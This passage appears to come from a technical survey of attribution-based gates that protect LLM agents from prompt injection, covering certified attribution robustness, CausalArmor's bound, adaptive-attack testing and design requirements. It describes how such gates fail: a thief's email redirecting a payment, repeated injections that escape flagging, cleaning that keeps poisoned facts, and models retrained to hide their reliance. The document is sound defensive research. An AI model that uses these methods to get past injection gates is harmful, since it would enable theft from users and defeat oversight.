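Stability helps when the attacker can make only small changes to an attack that the gate already blocks. If a malicious input scores 2 above the threshold, and no change of size ε can move the score by more than 2, the gate also blocks every variant within ε of that input. This guarantee does not cover an attack that starts from a different text.

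### A certificate for heat maps

A certificate is a proof that changing a particular input by less than a stated amount cannot have a certain effect. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves one for a variant of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. In each copy, the variant gives a 1 to the pixel values with the largest gradients and a 0 to the rest. It then averages each pixel value's scores across the copies.

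The certificate concerns the K highest-scoring pixel values. Let s₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th highest score, ρ the largest total change the attacker can make, σ the standard deviation of the added noise, and c an allowance for using a limited number of copies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s₍ᵢ₎ − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c ≥ s₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎

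then at least i of the top K pixel values stay in the top K, whatever the attacker does within the limit. The guarantee holds with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

For example, if K = 100 and i = 70, the comparison is between the 70th and 130th highest scores. With ρ = 0.03, σ = 0.15, c = 0.031 and a 70th score of 0.80, the left side is 0.60, so the certificate holds if the 130th score is 0.60 or less.

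Because of the allowance c, the method needs a lot of computation. SmoothGrad normally uses about 50 noisy copies. For a standard image with 150,528 pixel values, c is then 0.395, and the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces c to 0.031. They still found the bounds for ordinary SmoothGrad unsatisfactory, so they switched to scores of 0 and 1.

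Later papers improved on this result. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) reports a significantly tighter bound. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify individual pixels for any attribution method, without access to its internals.

For a gate, the weakness of the certificate by Levine and colleagues is that it holds whether or not the change to the image alters the classifier's decision. If a small change makes the classifier give the attacker's label, the certificate guarantees that the heat map will still resemble the original one. The attacker needs this in manipulation B, where the goal is to change the output while keeping the attribution normal-looking.

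### Pixels and rewritten text

The certificate also covers only very small changes. Levine and colleagues report results for ρ = 0.03, where ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this limit, an attacker could change a single pixel value by up to 7 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, or change every value equally by about a fiftieth of a level.

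Emails have no such limit, because the thief writes a new email of any length rather than slightly adjusting a clean one. The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of harm. Two emails with the same meaning may share almost no words, while changing a few digits of an account number sends the money to someone else. A certificate would be useful to a payment gate only if it covered everything an outsider could write in a span.

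Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, come closer to this because they consider hiding whole features instead of changing them slightly. Their attributions select a set of important features, and they use "stable" in a third sense, to mean that the model's prediction stays the same when more features are shown alongside the selected ones. They note that an attribution that selects every feature is "trivially stable", which is the same problem as with the constant score.

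Their method runs the model on many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ in each copy, and averages the results. Showing one more feature then changes the average probability of any answer by at most λ, because the feature is present in only that share of the copies. If the two most probable answers have average probabilities g₁ and g₂, the prediction cannot change until someone adds more than

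(g₁ − g₂) / (2λ)

features. With λ = 0.25, g₁ = 0.90 and g₂ = 0.05, this is 1.7, so the certificate covers one added feature. It can never cover more than two at that λ, and above λ = 0.5 it covers none. Xue and colleagues divided their images into 64 patches, so two features are a small part of the input. When they attacked the same models, the predictions often survived the addition of up to half the patches, which suggests that the certificate is very cautious.

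The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that hid each outside span at random and averaged its choices. With λ = 0.25, a single email could raise the average probability of a transfer by at most 0.25, whatever its contents. A gate needs this kind of guarantee, but the limit applies to the contractor's email as well as the thief's. If the correct account number appears only in the contractor's email, the correct transfer would also have an average probability of at most about 0.25. A thief who sent three emails could raise the limit for the theft to 0.75.

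### Guarantees about random changes

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the strict guarantee with a percentage. Their stability rate is the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by sampling additions at random, which works for any model and does not require smoothing. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples has to be at least

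ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of five percentage points with 95% confidence, this is 738 samples.

The method gives informative results for much larger additions than the older certificates, but an attacker does not choose additions at random. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an attribution selects the patches of a photograph that make the model recognise a sea turtle, and adding three particular patches changes the answer to "coral reef". They divide an image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 529,544 ways to add up to three others. A stability rate of 99.9% would still leave about 530 additions that change the answer, and an attacker needs only one. The confidence intervals that Gan and colleagues compute for attribution scores also describe randomly sampled noise.

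Jin and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on social media posts, treating each token as a feature. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient methods, and every method did better than random selection. On text, differences between the methods were much less clear, so a ranking from image experiments may not hold for an agent's emails.

### Training a model to have stable attributions

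Instead of smoothing the scores, a developer can train the model to resist manipulation. The usual way to protect a classifier is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. Levine and colleagues found that this hardly protects the attributions. When they attacked the heat maps of a network that classifies handwritten digits, 57.3% of the most important pixels stayed the same with ordinary training and 58.5% with adversarial training. Training aimed at the heat maps themselves raised the figure to over 80%, but it provides no certificate of robustness.

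The direct way to make attributions robust is to penalise the model during training whenever its attribution changes near a training example. If the attribution is a gradient, this requires the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute. Tang and colleagues' method, ATEX, avoids this by moving an image in directions perpendicular to its attribution and training the model to keep the same output there. If the output does not change in those directions, the gradient must keep pointing the same way.

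They compared ATEX with rounded functions alone on the small pictures of clothing described earlier. Under the strongest attack, ATEX raised the rank correlation between attributions before and after the attack from 0.54 to 0.69, and the overlap among the most important pixels from 0.48 to 0.70. The ATEX model was 87.0% accurate, compared with 88.4% when they trained it for the weakest attack.

These experiments concern manipulation A, so they do not measure whether a harmful output could pass a gate. Tang and colleagues say they care mainly about stability and do not need to specify the correct attribution, so a model trained this way could have stable but wrong attributions. An operator who uses a closed commercial model cannot retrain it and could apply such training only to the proxy. That would make the proxy's scores harder to change, but they would not describe the agent any better.

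### CausalArmor's bound

Kim and colleagues prove a result that concerns harmful actions directly. The probability that an attack on CausalArmor succeeds at any point in a run is at most

T × |Y| × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps, and |Y| is the number of harmful actions, which they count as malicious tools. The other two quantities are differences in log probability:

- β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action to any harmful one when the flagged spans are absent.
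- γ measures how much further the flagged spans, once cleaned, favour the right action over any harmful one.

After the cleaning, the log probability of the right action exceeds that of each harmful action by at least β + γ. Each harmful action is therefore at most exp(−(β + γ)) times as probable as the right one. Summing this over the harmful actions and the steps proves the bound.

With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, the bound is:

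| β + γ | How many times as probable the right action is | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 0.006 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 0.0003 |

A probability is never above 1, so the bound of 2.5 in the first row gives no information. At β + γ = 6, the bound still allows attacks to succeed in 12% of runs.

The guarantee depends on how large β and γ are, and Kim and colleagues do not estimate either. They argue that β is positive because strong models complete most ordinary tasks. But the share of tasks completed is an average, and β has to hold at the worst step and for the worst harmful action. As evidence for γ, they show that the user's request regains its influence after the cleaning, but they acknowledge that this does not measure γ for each harmful action.

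An attacker would target γ, because it rests on the assumption that the cleaning works. Suppose the user's own payment records contain the contractor's account, and CausalArmor flags only the thief's email. Without that email, the agent pays the contractor with probability 0.5 and the thief with probability 0.001, so β is 6.2. The cleaning model removes the email's instructions but keeps the statement that the contractor has a new account, because it looks like a relevant fact. If the agent now pays the contractor with probability 0.4 and the thief with probability 0.3, β + γ is only 0.29, and the bound is 37. Kim and colleagues say they do not expect their cleaning model to be perfect against future attacks.

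In the original invoice example, β fails too. The contractor's email is the only source of the correct account number, so CausalArmor would probably flag it along with the thief's. Without either email, the agent has neither account number and no basis for choosing between the transfers.

The bound also leaves out the detection step. If a thief repeats an injection so that CausalArmor flags nothing, it cleans nothing, and neither assumption has to hold. The formula also omits the gate's margin, which determines how many spans the gate flags. Kim and colleagues argue that a larger margin should tend to increase γ, but warn that rewriting more text can also remove facts the agent needs and so lower β.

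Counting harmful actions by tool also fails to distinguish paying the thief from paying the contractor, because both use the tool "send money". Counting every possible wrong account as its own action would distinguish them, but |Y| could then be a million or more. With a million harmful actions and 10 steps, the bound would fall below 1 only if β + γ exceeded 16.

### What a test can establish

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who can write anything in an email, so the evidence that a gate is robust has to come mainly from tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences that had seemed effective when tested only against static attacks. Tests can disprove a gate's robustness by finding one successful attack, but they can't prove it, because they can't try every possible attack.

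An attack can also fail for a technical reason that a better attacker would avoid. Many attacks on attributions follow a gradient toward the attacker's goal. The variant of SmoothGrad by Levine and colleagues gives each pixel value a 0 or a 1 in each noisy copy, which leaves no gradient to follow, so they attacked a relaxed version with intermediate values. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem because the usual networks have second derivatives of zero, and they switched to smooth functions so that the attack could work. A gate that only allows or blocks has no gradient either. The search by He and colleagues instead used a written description of the defence and a summary of what it had blocked.

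Even a good attack gives only a rough estimate of robustness when there are few test cases. AttriGuard's adaptive success rate of 6.56% on Gemini comes from four successes in 61 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. The sample is still large enough to distinguish AttriGuard from PromptArmor. The same search succeeded against PromptArmor in 18 of 61 cases, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below 18%.

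A test with no successes leaves uncertainty too. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Static attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in none of the 61 cases. With p = 4.8%, that would still happen 5% of the time, so a true rate of nearly 5% remains possible. The same formula gives the number of cases, all without a success, that an operator needs in order to rule out higher rates with 95% confidence:

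| True success rate below | Cases needed without a success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

When a theft is worth $88,000, an attack that succeeds 0.01% of the time can still be profitable. No test described so far includes close to 30,000 adaptive cases. He et al. allowed up to 200 attempts per case, so a test of that size could take about six million runs of the agent.

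The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the gate will face. In benchmarks like AgentDojo, many cases share the same user task or attacker's goal. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a website. An attacker who learned this would pursue only that goal, so the average over all 61 cases would understate the risk. A report on an adaptive test should therefore give the results for each goal, along with the number of attempts and what the attacker could see.

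### Requirements for a gate

The failures described so far suggest seven requirements for a gate that relies on attribution:

1. The designers state what the attacker can change and knows. Kim and colleagues called an attacker adaptive who never used CausalArmor's scores, so readers could easily overestimate what that test showed.

2. The operator can trust the model's weights, the proxy and the attribution code. Heo and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues retrained models to hide what they relied on, with little loss of accuracy in most cases.

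3. The operator validates the scores on the kind of input the agent will read. Attention Tracker did well on short texts but little better than guessing on AgentDojo's longer tool results. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their attributions, and for a gate these include what replaces a deleted span.

4. The tests include attacks in which several spans act together. Two copies of an injection can each get a deletion score of zero.

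5. The tests include attackers who adapt to the gate. No static attack got past MELON in the sample that He and colleagues used, but their adaptive search succeeded in most cases.

6. A wrong score leads to a safe result. When a gate only blocks or cleans high-scoring spans, a score that misses the thief's email lets the money go out.

7. The operator repeats the tests after changing the agent's model, the proxy or the format of the input. Guo's citation check caught false credits on one model but none on two others calibrated in the same way. Kim and colleagues also recommend retesting the proxy and the cleaning model periodically.

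Some of these requirements are much older than language models. In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources. He required that it be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

The first condition corresponds to the second requirement in the list. It covers the proxy model as well as the gate's own code.

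The second condition goes beyond the list. CausalArmor does not check the action the agent chooses after cleaning, so a harmful action can get through if the cleaning fails. An operator can fix this by sending the new action through the gate again, but this takes more computation and may require a limit on the number of rounds.

An attribution gate as a whole cannot meet the third condition. Its rule for comparing two scores takes one line of code, but the scores come from a neural network that may have 12 billion parameters, which nobody can test on every possible email. RTBAS comes closer because its guarantee rests on masking and on comparing labels, which ordinary code can do. People can analyse that code completely, although they still have to check that the labels and the policy are right.
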